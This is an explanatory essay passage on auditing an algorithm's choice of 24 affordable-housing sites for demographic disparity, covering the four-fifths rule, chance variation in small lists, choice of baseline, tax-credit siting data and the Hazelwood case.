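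The four-fifths rule allows a much smaller gap in percentage points than its name suggests. If a group's share of the baseline is *b*, an impact ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a representation ratio of 0.8/(1 − 0.2*b*). This is close to 0.8 for a very small group, 0.87 for a group with 41 percent of the baseline, and 0.95 for a group with 80 percent. The shortfall that the rule allows is 0.2*b*(1 − *b*)/(1 − 0.2*b*), which never exceeds 5.6 percentage points for any group size. A 20-point band allows a shortfall at least three and a half times as large. If 6 of the 24 sites were in majority-minority tracts, the algorithm would be choosing such tracts at less than half the rate of others, and the 20-point band would not flag this.

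A 20-percentage-point band cannot detect under-representation of a group that makes up less than 20 percent of the baseline, because a group cannot fall short by more than its entire share. Asian residents were about 16 percent of New York City's population in 2020. If a city programme served 10,000 people and excluded every Asian applicant, the gap would be about −16 points and the programme would pass the audit, even though the impact ratio would be zero. Similarly, a group that makes up more than 80 percent of the baseline could receive everything without being flagged as over-represented.

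The relative band avoids this problem but creates another when there are few sites. Suppose a type of tract makes up 6 percent of the city. Its proportional share of 24 sites is 1.44, so the band runs from 1.15 to 1.73 sites. One site is too few and two are too many, so an auditor would flag every possible list. The agencies' decision to exempt very small groups from the four-fifths rule therefore seems sensible, although their 2 percent cutoff would be too low for a list of 24.

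The result of the four-fifths rule also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) describes the rule as intuitively appealing but finds "many ambiguities" in its definition and use. An ambiguity can also arise outside hiring, when the outcome is a burden such as a tax inspection. Suppose a city inspects 8 percent of businesses in majority-minority tracts and 4 percent elsewhere. The ratio of inspection rates is 0.5, which fails the rule. But a city official could count avoiding inspection as the benefit, which makes the rates 92 and 96 percent and the ratio 0.96, which passes. When an algorithm selects a small fraction of candidates, the ratio of non-selection rates will nearly always be close to 1, because almost everyone avoids selection. An auditor therefore has to count the scarce outcome, whether it is a benefit or a burden.

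### Should the threshold be fixed?

With a fixed threshold, anyone can check the calculation, and an agency knows before it chooses the sites what will count as a problem. Staff also don't have to investigate differences too small to matter. Perhaps the most important advantage is that an agency cannot loosen the threshold after seeing the results, as transit agencies can when they set their own.

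But people who know the threshold in advance can also aim for it. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths" Rule*, point out that the rule began as a check on practices already in use, whereas software developers adopt such measures as targets while they build a model. They warn that this changes developers' incentives and makes the measure easier to game. For example, a developer whose system puts 8 of 24 sites in majority-minority tracts could replace one of the other sites with one in such a tract and pass the four-fifths rule with 9. The swap might put housing on a worse lot, and it would not fix whatever caused the shortfall.

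The stronger objection to a single number is that the same percentage can represent very different losses. AURA's initiative is meant to produce 15,000 homes. If majority-minority tracts have 41 percent of the baseline, their proportional share would be 6,150 homes, and under a 20 percent relative band the city could build 1,230 fewer without a flag. If the city were distributing 200 park benches, the allowed shortfall would be 16. It is hard to see why an auditor should treat these shortfalls alike, especially since homes stay in place for decades and benches can be moved.

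An auditor can make the threshold depend on the stakes by comparing the cost of an investigation with the harm it might prevent. Let *C* be the cost of investigating, *p* the probability that an investigation leads to a full correction, and *H* the harm done by each percentage point of the gap. Investigating is worthwhile when the gap exceeds *C*/(*pH*). Suppose an investigation costs $50,000 and half of investigations lead to a full correction. In the housing programme, each percentage point is 150 homes. If each misplaced home does $10,000 of harm, *H* is $1.5 million and the threshold is less than a tenth of a point. For the benches, each point is two benches. If each misplaced bench does $500 of harm, *H* is $1,000 and the threshold is 100 points.

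These figures are invented, but the results differ so much that more accurate figures would probably not change the conclusion. For a big housing programme, the auditor should investigate regardless of the gap's size, since a single site out of 24 moves the share by 4 points. For the benches, a city could reasonably skip the investigation. A threshold of around 20 percent is most useful for programmes between these extremes, where only some gaps justify the cost of an investigation.

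This approach requires someone to estimate the harm, and an agency that wants to avoid scrutiny will estimate it low. Transit agencies face the same temptation because they can choose their own thresholds. A city council or regulator could remove most of this temptation by setting a few thresholds in advance for different kinds of programme, with tighter ones for housing and inspections than for street furniture. It would also need to specify which of the three kinds of 20 percent it means.

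## How far can chance alone move the result when few sites are chosen?

A tolerance band defines how large a gap an auditor will accept, but a process with no preference for any kind of neighbourhood can still produce a result outside the band by chance. With 24 sites, this can happen close to half the time.

### A lottery with 24 draws

Suppose New York picked its 24 sites by lottery, and each had a 41 percent chance of being in a majority-minority tract, independently of where the others fell. AURA's developers used 41 percent as their baseline. That is probably too low, but the calculation is the same for any figure.

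The chance that the first ten sites fall in majority-minority tracts and the other 14 do not is 0.41¹⁰ × 0.59¹⁴, a tiny number. But ten such sites can turn up in 1,961,256 different orders, all equally likely, and together these have a probability of 16 percent. The general formula is

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where n is the number of sites, p is the chance for each one, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k sites out of n. Statisticians call this the binomial distribution. The average result here is 24 × 0.41, or 9.84 sites. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, is √(24 × 0.41 × 0.59), or 2.4 sites. That is 10 percentage points.

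A fair lottery produces ten sites, the closest possible match to the baseline, in only about one draw in six. The relative 20 percent band allows 8 to 11 sites. Seventeen percent of fair draws give seven or fewer and 24 percent give twelve or more, so the audit raises a false alarm, flagging an unbiased process, 41 percent of the time. (The baseline is also 41 percent, by coincidence.) The four-fifths rule, applied in both directions, allows only 9 to 11 sites and raises a false alarm 54 percent of the time. The 20-point band allows 6 to 14 sites and raises a false alarm only 6 percent of the time.

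That last figure is close to the 5 percent that statisticians often accept. In *Castaneda*, a 1977 case about jury selection, the US Supreme Court approved a criterion of "two or three standard deviations". *Use of Statistical Evidence in Employment Discrimination Litigation*, by Vining, McPhillips and Boardman, describes this criterion as consistent with the 5 percent level. For 24 sites and a 41 percent baseline, two standard deviations on either side of the average also gives a range of 6 to 14 sites, but this match is a coincidence. With 100 sites, 20 points would be about four standard deviations, and a large bias could go undetected within the band.

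### Real disparities that pass

The wide band produces few false alarms, but it also causes the audit to miss real biases. An auditor can estimate how many it would miss by rerunning the lottery with a chance other than the fair 41 percent.

| Chance that each site is in a majority-minority tract | Lists that pass the relative band (8 to 11 sites) | Lists that pass the 20-point band (6 to 14 sites) |
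|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 34% |
| 30% | 40% | 77% |
| 41% (fair) | 59% | 94% |
| 50% | 39% | 84% |
| 60% | 11% | 51% |

If the true chance of choosing a majority-minority tract is 60 percent, the process passes the 20-point band about half the time. Those passes could be defended, because 60 percent is 19 points above the baseline and the band is meant to allow a gap of that size. If the true chance is 20 percent, majority-minority tracts get about half their share. The true gap is then 21 points, which is outside the band, but a third of the lists still pass.

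The relative band detects large biases better but is poor at distinguishing a moderate bias from none. At a true chance of 30 percent, the process picks majority-minority tracts at 62 percent of the rate of other tracts and passes 40 percent of the time. A fair process passes 59 percent of the time, so an auditor can infer very little from a pass alone about which process produced the list.

Knowing the exact count helps somewhat. AURA's list apparently had ten of its 24 sites in majority-minority tracts. A fair lottery would produce that count 16 percent of the time, and a lottery with a 30 percent chance of placing each site in such a tract would produce it 8 percent of the time. Someone who thought the two lotteries equally likely beforehand should now consider the fair one about twice as likely as the other. This falls far short of establishing that the algorithm's choices "align with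 city demographics".

A floor like AURA's minimum of eight sites in majority-minority tracts can make a pass even less informative. Suppose an agency held lotteries and redrew any list below that floor. The fair lottery would then pass the relative band 71 percent of the time, and the lottery with the 30 percent chance would pass 93 percent of the time. The biased lottery passes more often because the floor removes its low results and it rarely produces high ones. AURA optimises under the constraint instead of redrawing, so these percentages don't carry over directly, but a floor can make a system that leans away from such tracts more likely to pass than a fair one.

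### The same errors in hiring

Statisticians noticed both kinds of error in the four-fifths rule within about a year of its adoption. Greenberg (1979), in *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, calculated them for two and three groups of applicants over a range of true pass rates. Greenberg concluded that the rule would miss a large number of actual cases of discrimination and wrongly flag fair employers "a substantial fraction of the time". Greenberg also worked out how many applicants per group an employer would need, for up to ten groups. The number of groups matters because the gap between the highest and lowest observed pass rates will usually be wider with ten groups than with two, even if everyone has the same true chance of passing.

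Boardman (1979), in *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, a companion article in the same journal, changed one assumption by having the employer decide in advance how many people to select. The model gives exact probabilities for both errors. This assumption fits a housing agency more closely, because an agency usually decides how many sites it wants before it looks for them.

Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, used simulations to measure how often the four-fifths rule gives false alarms. They generated pools of 200, 400 and 2,000 applicants and put each pool through two stages of selection. Minority and majority scores came from identical distributions, so any adverse impact the rule flagged was due to chance. With 200 applicants, 12 percent of them from minorities, the rule still flagged adverse impact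 10 to 35 percent of the time when employers were selective.

A firm with 200 applicants, 12 percent of them from a minority group, has 24 minority applicants, which is also the number of sites on AURA's list. If the firm hires a tenth of all applicants in a single step, it will hire 2.4 of these 24 on average. Hiring one or none breaks the four-fifths rule if the majority's rate is 10 percent, and chance alone produces one or none 29 percent of the time. Even with 200 applicants, the verdict depends on whether the firm hires one minority applicant or two.

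Roth and colleagues then added a significance test to every flag, which removed many of the false alarms. For the smaller pools they used Fisher's exact test, which takes the number of jobs as given and calculates how often handing them out at random would produce a disparity at least as large as the one observed. In a second set of simulations they gave the groups realistic differences in test scores, and firms that used a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview broke the four-fifths rule about 75 percent of the time. A flag is therefore informative, but how informative depends on how common real differences are among the employers or algorithms under audit.

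Adding a significance test also removes true alarms. Collins and Morris (2008), in *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, compared several test statistics on small samples. They found significance testing to be of limited value because every test had low power, meaning a low probability of detecting a disparity that is really there. In the 24-site lottery, for example, a test at roughly the 5 percent level flags any result outside 6 to 14 sites. If the true chance is 30 percent, it does so only 23 percent of the time. A better formula would not help much, because 24 sites provide too little information.

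### How many sites would be enough?

For large numbers of sites, about 95 percent of fair draws fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the baseline. If a group has baseline share *b*, the standard deviation of its share among *n* sites is √(*b*(1 − *b*)/*n*). The relative band extends 0.2*b* on either side. Setting 0.2*b* equal to 1.96 standard deviations and solving for *n* gives

*n* = (1.96/0.2)² × (1 − *b*)/*b* ≈ 96 × (1 − *b*)/*b*

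A type of tract with 41 percent of the baseline needs about 138 sites before a fair draw stays inside the band 95 percent of the time. A group with 16 percent needs about 500, and a group with 5 percent needs about 1,800. Smaller groups need more sites because the band shrinks in proportion to the group's share, while random variation shrinks only with the square root of that share. No city will build 1,800 housing projects in one round, but a city might well carry out 1,800 boiler inspections, so a rule that is unworkable for housing could be reasonable for inspections.

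These numbers control only false alarms. With 138 sites, a process whose true chance is 30 percent instead of 41 would pass the relative band more than a fifth of the time. The auditor would need about 150 sites for a significance test at the 5 percent level to detect the difference four times in five.

How far chance can move the result depends on the number of sites chosen or, for a small group, the number that group would be expected to receive. Having many candidates does not make up for choosing few. *What Happened in Hazelwood* (1984), an article on statistics in employment cases, gives a real example. PPG Industries received applications for utility crew jobs from 2,499 white and 1,050 Black people in 1977, and hired 86 and 24 of them, respectively. The impact ratio was 0.66, well below the four-fifths threshold. Even with over 3,500 applicants, the disparity was not statistically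 significant, because the shortfall was only about eight hires. Similarly, an auditor with 24 chosen sites gains little from the 12,847 parcels that AURA reportedly searched.

The obvious remedy is to pool several rounds, and the federal hiring guidelines recommend something similar when numbers are small. Six rounds of 24 sites would make 144. But pooling is only appropriate if the selector stayed roughly the same throughout. A city that retrains its model or changes its weights every year would be averaging over different systems.

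### Groups too small to pass, or to fail

Because sites come in whole numbers, the relative band can flag every possible list when a group is very small, and adding sites can fix the problem and then bring it back. For a group with 3 percent of the baseline, every list of 24 sites fails, since zero sites for the group is too few and one is too many. A list of 28 to 41 sites passes if it gives the group exactly one. Every list of 42 to 55 sites fails again, because one is now too few and two are too many.

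A significance test has the opposite defect, because it can miss deliberate exclusion. A fair lottery leaves a 3 percent group with no sites 48 percent of the time, so the test would not flag an algorithm that gave the group none on purpose. It would flag zero sites only in a list of at least 99, where the probability of that happening by chance falls below 5 percent.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated how many members of a group an accept-or-reject algorithm must reject before a test at the 5 percent level can find that it treats the group worse. If the algorithm rejects half of all people, it must reject at least nine members of a group of ten. If it rejects 90 percent of all people, even a group whose members are all rejected must have at least 35 members. Smaller groups fall in what they call a "no-power" zone, where no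 outcome could count as evidence. Ferrara (2026) includes this work in a doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, and describes such boundaries as the resolution limit of a fairness audit.

Site selectors reject nearly every candidate, so chance alone can exclude a large group. An even-handed algorithm that rejects 90 percent of people would reject all 35 members of a group about 2.5 percent of the time. If 24 sites were drawn at random from AURA's 12,847 parcels, a type of neighbourhood would need to contain about 14 percent of the parcels, or 1,800 of them, for its chance of getting no sites to be that low. For any smaller type, an auditor who has only the list of sites cannot distinguish total exclusion from bad luck at the 2.5 percent level.

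Because sites come in whole numbers, the false alarm rate can also jump when the list changes by a single site. Under the relative band with a 41 percent baseline, a fair list of 22 sites has a 52 percent chance of a false alarm, while a fair list of 23 has a 40 percent chance. Dropping one site after a public hearing, for reasons unrelated to demographics, can therefore change the odds of a flag considerably.

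Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, called this effect "jaggedness" and studied how it affects measures of a classifier's performance for different groups. They took ten groups from two datasets, one of criminal defendants and one of incomes from census data, and drew a million random samples at each size from 5 to 150. The distortion caused by sample size was significant below about 50 people and negligible by about 100.

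This does not establish that 100 cases are enough for a tolerance band, which is a stricter test. Briscoe and colleagues measured how far small samples move a metric from its value in the whole group. With 100 sites, the result of a fair lottery still falls outside the relative band 8 percent of the time for a group that makes up 41 percent of the baseline, and 49 percent of the time for a group that makes up 5 percent. Briscoe and colleagues also count the cases in which a metric is undefined because its formula divides by zero. An impact ratio is undefined if one type of tract contains no eligible lots, since the selection rate for that type is zero divided by zero. An auditor should report the ratio as missing, because a spreadsheet that fills in 0 or 1 will make it look like extreme disparity or perfect parity.

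### Small pools and neighbouring sites

The binomial formula assumes that every draw has the same chance of landing in a majority-minority tract. But the city doesn't put lots back after choosing them, so each one it picks in such a tract leaves slightly fewer for later draws. When *n* sites are chosen from a pool of *N* lots, the correction for this multiplies the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1). With 12,847 parcels and 24 sites, the factor is 0.998, which is close enough to 1 to ignore.

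Chance moves the result less when the eligible pool is small. Suppose a city owns 100 vacant lots, 41 of them in majority-minority tracts, and picks 24. The relative band gives a false alarm in 35 percent of fair draws, compared with 41 percent when the pool is large, and the 20-point band does so in 3 percent, compared with 6 percent. If the city had to use every lot it owned, the list would match the pool exactly.

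The formula also assumes that each site's location is independent of the others, but available sites are often clustered. A city might get three lots at once when a railway sells a disused yard, or rezone a corridor so that most of its feasible sites are along one avenue. Such sites share a neighbourhood and tend to share a tract type, so each additional site adds little information to the first.

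*What Happened in Hazelwood* shows in an endnote how much clustering can matter. Two groups of 100 have success rates of 40 and 60 percent. If the 200 individuals are independent, the 20-point difference is 2.83 standard errors (a standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate), well beyond the usual cutoff of about two. But if they come in clusters of four that succeed or fail together, each group has only 25 independent results. The same 20-point difference is then 1.41 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

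If AURA's 24 sites were eight groups of three neighbours, each group entirely in one type of tract, the fair lottery would have eight draws. The relative band would give a false alarm 72 percent of the time and the 20-point band 29 percent. Real clusters are rarely so uniform. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of sites as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of sites, *m* is the size of each cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between sites within it. With clusters of three and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number for 24 sites is 12.

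Rules that spread sites out have the reverse effect. Suppose half of the 24 sites must go to districts where a site has a 70 percent chance of landing in a majority-minority tract, and half to districts where the chance is 12 percent. The average is still 41 percent, but the standard deviation drops from 2.4 sites to 1.9, so the simple lottery overstates the noise. An auditor needs a map of the sites to tell which way to correct the estimate, and the published figures for AURA do not include one.

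### Reporting a range

A flag or a pass doesn't show how uncertain the result is. The auditor could instead publish the range of underlying chances that fit the data. Ferrara and colleagues recommend this for small groups, using Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes which values seem plausible beforehand, and updates it with the data. This produces a credible interval, which has, say, a 95 percent probability of containing the true value if the prior was reasonable.

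The procedure counts the people selected and rejected, inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a standard large-sample test. Otherwise, it starts from a flat prior, which favours no particular combination of outcomes, and draws many possible sets of true rates consistent with the counts. It then takes the middle 95 percent of the resulting differences between groups, and if that interval excludes zero, it reports a violation.

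They compared it with a fixed limit of 10 percentage points on records of criminal defendants and on census income data, retraining a classifier on 20 random splits of each dataset. For one small group of defendants, the fixed limit signalled unfairness in roughly half of the splits, depending on which people happened to fall in the test set. The Bayesian interval gave the same answer every time: no violation. For one large group in the income data, the fixed limit found nothing while the interval revealed a small but consistent disparity. (Ferrara and colleagues describe the four-fifths rule as a limit of 0.2 on the difference between rates. It is a limit on their ratio, so even specialists mix up the meanings of 20 percent.)

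Repeated findings of "no violation" mean less for small groups, because a test with little power will keep returning that result whether or not there is a violation. The width of the interval is more useful than the verdict. With a flat prior, ten majority-minority sites out of 24 give a 95 percent credible interval from 24 to 61 percent for the underlying chance. AURA might have been choosing majority-minority tracts at less than half the rate of others, or at more than twice the rate. An equivalence test checks whether the data show that a disparity is smaller than a stated limit. Here it would not support a claim of fairness under the relative band. At the usual 5 percent level it would narrowly support one under the 20-point band, but that band includes any underlying chance from 21 to 61 percent.

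Ferrara and colleagues concede that even a flat prior is a modelling choice. An agency could exploit that choice. Suppose the agency argues that its record deserves some trust and uses a prior worth 20 earlier sites, split exactly in line with the 41 percent baseline. The interval narrows to about 27 to 56 percent, entirely because of the assumption that the agency had been fair. An auditor who uses such a prior should publish the flat-prior result alongside.

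Briscoe and colleagues propose a correction that needs the same caution. Their method adds a few imaginary cases to a small group, with outcomes in the proportions found among everyone else. This brought the estimates closer to the whole group's true value in every experiment they ran. But an auditor is usually looking for a difference between the group and everyone else, and the method shrinks that difference. Adding ten imaginary cases to ten real ones, which is within the range they recommend, halves any gap in selection rates. The method may give a better estimate of the group's rate on average, but it is poorly suited to looking for discrimination.

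### An algorithm does not draw lots

AURA's developers could object that none of this applies to AURA, because its sites were not drawn by lottery. AURA searched for plans that scored well, and planners picked one. The 24 sites are all the sites there are, so they can't be an unlucky sample of a larger population.

Courts and their experts have dealt with the same objection in employment cases, where the data often cover all of a firm's employees. Vining and colleagues accept that statistical inference is generally inappropriate for such data, unless the data come from a process that applies an employer's policies to random inputs or can stand for a sample from a longer period.

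Whether the exceptions apply depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the question is how this round of housing was distributed, the objection is right. Ten of the 24 sites are in majority-minority tracts, and that count needs no margin of error. Residents of a neighbourhood that received no flats are no better off because a lottery could have produced the same result.

The exceptions fit quite well if the question is whether AURA tends to avoid certain neighbourhoods. The parcels available in a given year depend on who died, who went bankrupt and which agency moved its depot. In a different year, the same software would have had different parcels to choose from and produced a different list. The lottery models that variation rather than how the software works. It is used to measure how far a list could drift from the baseline if tract type played no part in the choice.

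A lottery can be a poor baseline, because an employer tries to hire the best applicants and a site selector looks for cheap land near a station. Their choices will differ from a lottery's for reasons that may be legitimate. *What Happened in Hazelwood* argues on these grounds that a binomial test alone is unsatisfactory evidence of discrimination, since many of its assumptions do not hold in employment. The paper prefers the four-fifths rule, which it interprets as requiring a difference that is both statistically significant and large. In one of its examples, 89.5 percent of Black employees and 96.6 percent of white employees passed a promotion test. The difference was almost four standard errors, so chance was a very unlikely explanation, but the courts did not consider the difference substantial.

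More data would not correct a comparison with an unsuitable lottery. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* polled 2.4 million Americans and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the presidential election with 43 percent of the vote. He won with 62 percent. The poll was wrong because the people who replied were not typical of those who voted. Auditing a thousand sites against an unsuitable lottery would likewise give a precise but wrong answer. An auditor can improve the lottery by drawing whole plans at random from those that satisfy the zoning, budget and transit rules.

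AURA's developers could also have measured some of the variation directly by comparing the lists from its 20 trained versions and from the planners' 47 adjustments. If the share of sites in majority-minority tracts stayed between 38 and 45 percent throughout, the final figure would look like a stable property of the system. If it ranged from 20 to 65 percent, that would suggest the final list matched the city by luck, or because someone stopped adjusting when it did. The lists would all use the same parcels, so they would not be independent and would show only part of the uncertainty, but they would still be more informative than one list.

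The objection also weakens the case of a developer who wants to rely on a pass. If no chance model applies to AURA's choices, neither an imbalance on the list nor a match is evidence of whether the software is biased. The 42 percent would then describe 24 sites in one city and give no grounds for expecting the next 24 to look the same.

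## Which population should the chosen sites be compared with?

After allowing for chance, an auditor still has to decide which population the chosen sites should resemble. That decision can change the result more than chance does.

### One list, five baselines

Suppose an algorithm picks 24 housing sites in an invented city, and 12 of them, or 50 percent, are in majority-minority tracts. An auditor could compare that 50 percent with any of the invented figures below.

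| Baseline | Share in majority-minority tracts | What the comparison tests | Representation ratio | Result under a 20 percent relative band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All residents | 40% | Whether sites follow population | 1.25 | Too many |
| Eligible pool (lots the rules allow) | 52% | Whether the algorithm prefers some of the lots open to it | 0.96 | Pass |
| Households in need of housing | 65% | Whether sites follow need | 0.77 | Too few |
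| Applicants on the waiting list | 60% | Whether sites follow requests | 0.83 | Pass |
| Sites that officials chose in the past | 75% | Whether the algorithm has changed the pattern | 0.67 | Too few |

The proportional share for majority-minority tracts ranges from 9.6 sites with the resident baseline to 18 with the past sites. The standard deviation in a fair lottery for 24 sites is only about 2.4 sites, so the choice of baseline matters more here than luck. A mayor could say that minority neighbourhoods got 25 percent more than their share, while an opponent could say they got a third less than before.

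These figures could easily occur together. The city might own more vacant lots in minority neighbourhoods because it demolished more buildings there, and overcrowded households might be more common there too. There could be fewer applicants than families in need because some families have given up on the waiting list.

Past choices are the weakest standard of fairness, since they may have been unfair themselves. They are useful for measuring change. Reina, Wegmann and Guerra (2019), in *Are Location Affordability and Fair Housing on a Collision Course?*, cite an estimate for New York City and seven surrounding counties. It puts 77 percent of the tax-credit homes that opened there between 1998 and 2007 in majority-minority neighbourhoods. AURA's 42 percent, which looked balanced against a 41 percent baseline, is little more than half of that. (The comparison is rough, because the older figure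 counts homes rather than sites and includes suburbs.)

Applicants have asked for the service, but last year's are a poor baseline for this year's sites because who applies depends on where the agency builds. Cook, Li and Binder (2024), in *Where to Build Affordable Housing?*, studied tenants of tax-credit housing in the 50 most populous US metropolitan areas and ranked neighbourhoods by schools, jobs, transit, poverty and upward mobility. Tenants in the top quarter of neighbourhoods were three times as likely to be white as those in the bottom quarter, although the eligibility rules were the same. In their model of Chicago, many white and moderate-need households apply only for homes in the better neighbourhoods, where they take places that would have gone to families willing to live anywhere.

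### Where tax credits put housing

Subsidised housing in the United States shows the effect of the baseline. States award the Low-Income Housing Tax Credit to developers, who apply for far more than is available. Federal law gives a larger credit to projects in low-income areas designated as Qualified Census Tracts, and requires states to prefer projects there if they contribute to a revitalisation plan. Developers are therefore likely to propose sites in places that are poorer than the city as a whole.

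*Low-Income Housing Tax Credit Could Do More to Expand Opportunity* (Fischer, 2018) measures where homes funded by the tax credit are located, covering projects that opened between 1987 and 2016. It was published by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research institute. The figure for low-income renters in high-poverty neighbourhoods comes from a summary by NLIHC, a housing advocacy group, titled *Report Recommends Improvements to the Low Income Housing Tax Credit Program* (2018).

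| | In high-poverty neighbourhoods (at least 30% poor) | In low-poverty neighbourhoods (under 10% poor) |
|---|---|---|
| Tax-credit homes | 34% | 15% |
| All rented homes | 18% | 28% |
| Renters with incomes below 60% of the area median | 24% | 21% |

The programme exists mainly for the renters in the last row. Tax-credit homes are 1.9 times as likely as rented homes in general to be in high-poverty neighbourhoods, but only 1.4 times as likely as the homes of these target renters. The gap between tax-credit homes (34 percent) and all rented homes (18 percent) is 16 points. Where the target renters already live accounts for 6 of those points, but not for the other 10.

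In some states, the choice of baseline determines whether tax-credit homes look over-represented or under-represented in low-poverty neighbourhoods. In Kansas, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, 27 percent of tax-credit homes are in these neighbourhoods, compared with 25 percent of target renters and 32 percent of all rented homes. A state official defending the programme and a fair-housing lawyer criticising it could therefore each cite a correct comparison.

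Matching where the target renters live is a weak standard, though, and nationally the tax credit does not meet even that. Poor renters live where they can afford to, so their addresses partly reflect the shortage of cheap homes elsewhere. A programme that distributed its homes in exactly the same way would leave segregation as it was.

An auditor can be more confident about the direction of a disparity when it is the same under every reasonable baseline. In *The LIHTC Program, Racially/Ethnically Concentrated Areas of Poverty, and High-Opportunity Neighborhoods*, McClure, Williamson and colleagues (2020) found that about 15 percent of tax-credit homes are in metropolitan tracts where white residents are a minority and more than 40 percent of people are poor. These tracts make up 4.3 percent of all tracts and contain 3.2 percent of the population, 5.5 percent of rented homes and 8.7 percent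 of poor people. The representation ratio falls from 4.6 against the population to 1.7 against poor people, but it stays well above 1. McClure and colleagues think the excess probably comes from revitalisation plans, though that would not settle whether it is fair.

Even an extreme figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. McClure and colleagues report that evidence in the 2015 Supreme Court case about Texas showed that 92 percent of Dallas's tax-credit homes were in tracts where fewer than half of residents were white. That share would be far above the baseline if half of the city's low-income renters lived in such tracts, but close to it if 90 percent did.

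### Where projects go and how big they are

Auditors also need to separate the choice of a neighbourhood from the amount of housing built there. *Priorities for Siting Low-Income Housing Tax Credit Developments in Greater Boston* (Cross, 2017) found that tracts with higher poverty rates and larger shares of Black residents tended to have more tax-credit homes. *Balancing act* (Shamsuddin and Cross, 2020) examined the two questions separately for the Boston region. It found that race was associated with whether a neighbourhood had any tax-credit housing, and poverty with how much it had. Among neighbourhoods with tax-credit housing, the homes were not more heavily concentrated in Black or poor neighbourhoods.

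A total can mix up the decision about where to build with the decision about how large to make each project. Suppose 20 percent of majority-Black tracts have a project, compared with 10 percent of other tracts, and every project has 80 homes. Majority-Black tracts then average 16 homes and other tracts average 8. The difference comes entirely from siting, but someone who saw only these averages might suspect that the agency builds bigger projects in Black neighbourhoods. An auditor should use all tracts as the baseline to study siting, and only the tracts that have a project to study size.

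### How a match with the eligible pool can hide bias

An algorithm can match its eligible pool perfectly because the rules have already removed the sites that would have made the list fair. Let *s* be a group's share of the chosen sites, *e* its share of the eligible pool and *b* its share of the residents. Then

*s*/*b* = (*s*/*e*) × (*e*/*b*)

The ratio *s*/*e* measures the algorithm's choices within the pool, and *e*/*b* measures how the rules changed the pool's makeup. Their product is *s*/*b*, which in the invented city is 0.96 × 1.30 = 1.25. Majority-minority tracts got more than their share because the rules favoured them, although the algorithm very slightly favoured other tracts.

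Many states have required local governments to approve tax-credit projects, or have favoured projects with such approval. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities warns that this can give well-off communities a veto. Suppose 60 percent of a region's residents live in majority-white suburbs, but vetoes leave only 20 percent of the eligible lots there. If an algorithm puts 20 percent of its sites in those suburbs, *s*/*e* is 1, and an audit against the eligible pool finds no disparity. But *e*/*b* is 0.33, so the suburbs receive only a third of the sites they would get in proportion to their population.

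Rules with no obvious connection to race can change the pool just as much. McClure and colleagues rank tracts by poverty, schools, employment and transport costs, and call the top two fifths high-opportunity. Of these 26,335 tracts, 1,001 (3.8 percent) have a Black or Hispanic majority, compared with 18.5 percent of all metropolitan tracts. If a city allowed subsidised housing only in high-opportunity tracts, *e*/*b* for neighbourhoods with a Black or Hispanic majority would be about 0.21.

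A rule that favours cheap transport works in the opposite direction. Reina and colleagues divide tracts into fifths by transport cost. The cheapest fifth is home to 27 percent of Black residents, 27 percent of Hispanic residents and 13 percent of white residents. If a city limited its pool to those tracts, Black residents would be about twice as likely as white residents to live in an eligible one. By 2014, 27 states were giving extra points to projects near transit stations. After its Supreme Court case, Texas rewrote its rules to favour low-poverty neighbourhoods with good schools, which in Texan cities are mostly places where people need a car.

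Both rules have reasonable purposes, so an *e*/*b* far from 1 does not prove discrimination. Someone should still have to justify that ratio, which can't happen if the audit starts from the pool and takes the rules as given.

### Hazelwood: which teachers count?

American courts have argued for decades about which baseline to use. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a well-known Supreme Court case, the federal government accused a suburban district near St. Louis of discriminating against Black teachers. In the first two school years after federal employment discrimination law began to cover public employers, the district hired 405 teachers, of whom 15 (3.7 percent) were Black.

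| Baseline | Black share | Proportional number of hires | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils in the district | 2.3% | 9 | 1.6 |
| Teachers in St. Louis County | 5.7% | 23 | 0.65 |
| Teachers in the county and the city of St. Louis | 15.4% | 62 | 0.24 |

The trial judge compared teachers with pupils and saw nothing suspicious. The Supreme Court rejected that comparison because teachers should be compared with people qualified to teach. It accepted a comparison with the general population for jobs such as truck driving, which many people can do or learn fairly easily. By this reasoning, an auditor of housing sites should exclude lots that nobody could build on from the comparison.

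The harder question was whether to include the city. The district argued that St. Louis distorted the figure for the area by trying to keep a teaching staff that was half Black. Excluding the city reduced the shortfall from more than six standard deviations to less than two, which is small enough that chance might explain it.

The U.S. Supreme Court did not choose between the two figures. It sent the case back for the trial judge to consider how far the city's policy had changed the make-up of its staff, whether the city had attracted teachers who would otherwise have applied to Hazelwood, and whether the city's Black teachers would have preferred to work in districts like Hazelwood. The answer might be an intermediate figure. These questions adapt well to housing. If an agency says that it could not have built in some district, an auditor can ask whether land was for sale there and whether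 the agency's own earlier decisions had made that land unavailable.

Justice Stevens, who dissented, thought the evidence was already good enough. A third of the district's recent hires had been living in the city, so the city was plainly part of the market. Stevens estimated that fair hiring would have produced perhaps 30 or 40 Black teachers. An auditor who can't settle on one baseline can likewise check whether the conclusion holds across a range of plausible ones.

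Both sides saw the appeal of data on actual applicants, but nobody had clear figures. Justice White (1977), in *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a case decided the same day, joined the Hazelwood opinion with reservations about its neglect of such data. But applicants would have been a flawed baseline, because a district that discourages Black people from applying can appear not to discriminate if it hires fairly from those who still apply. In the early 1960s the Hazelwood district had sent recruiters to predominantly white colleges and had not seriously recruited at Missouri's two predominantly Black four-year colleges.

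### Police stops

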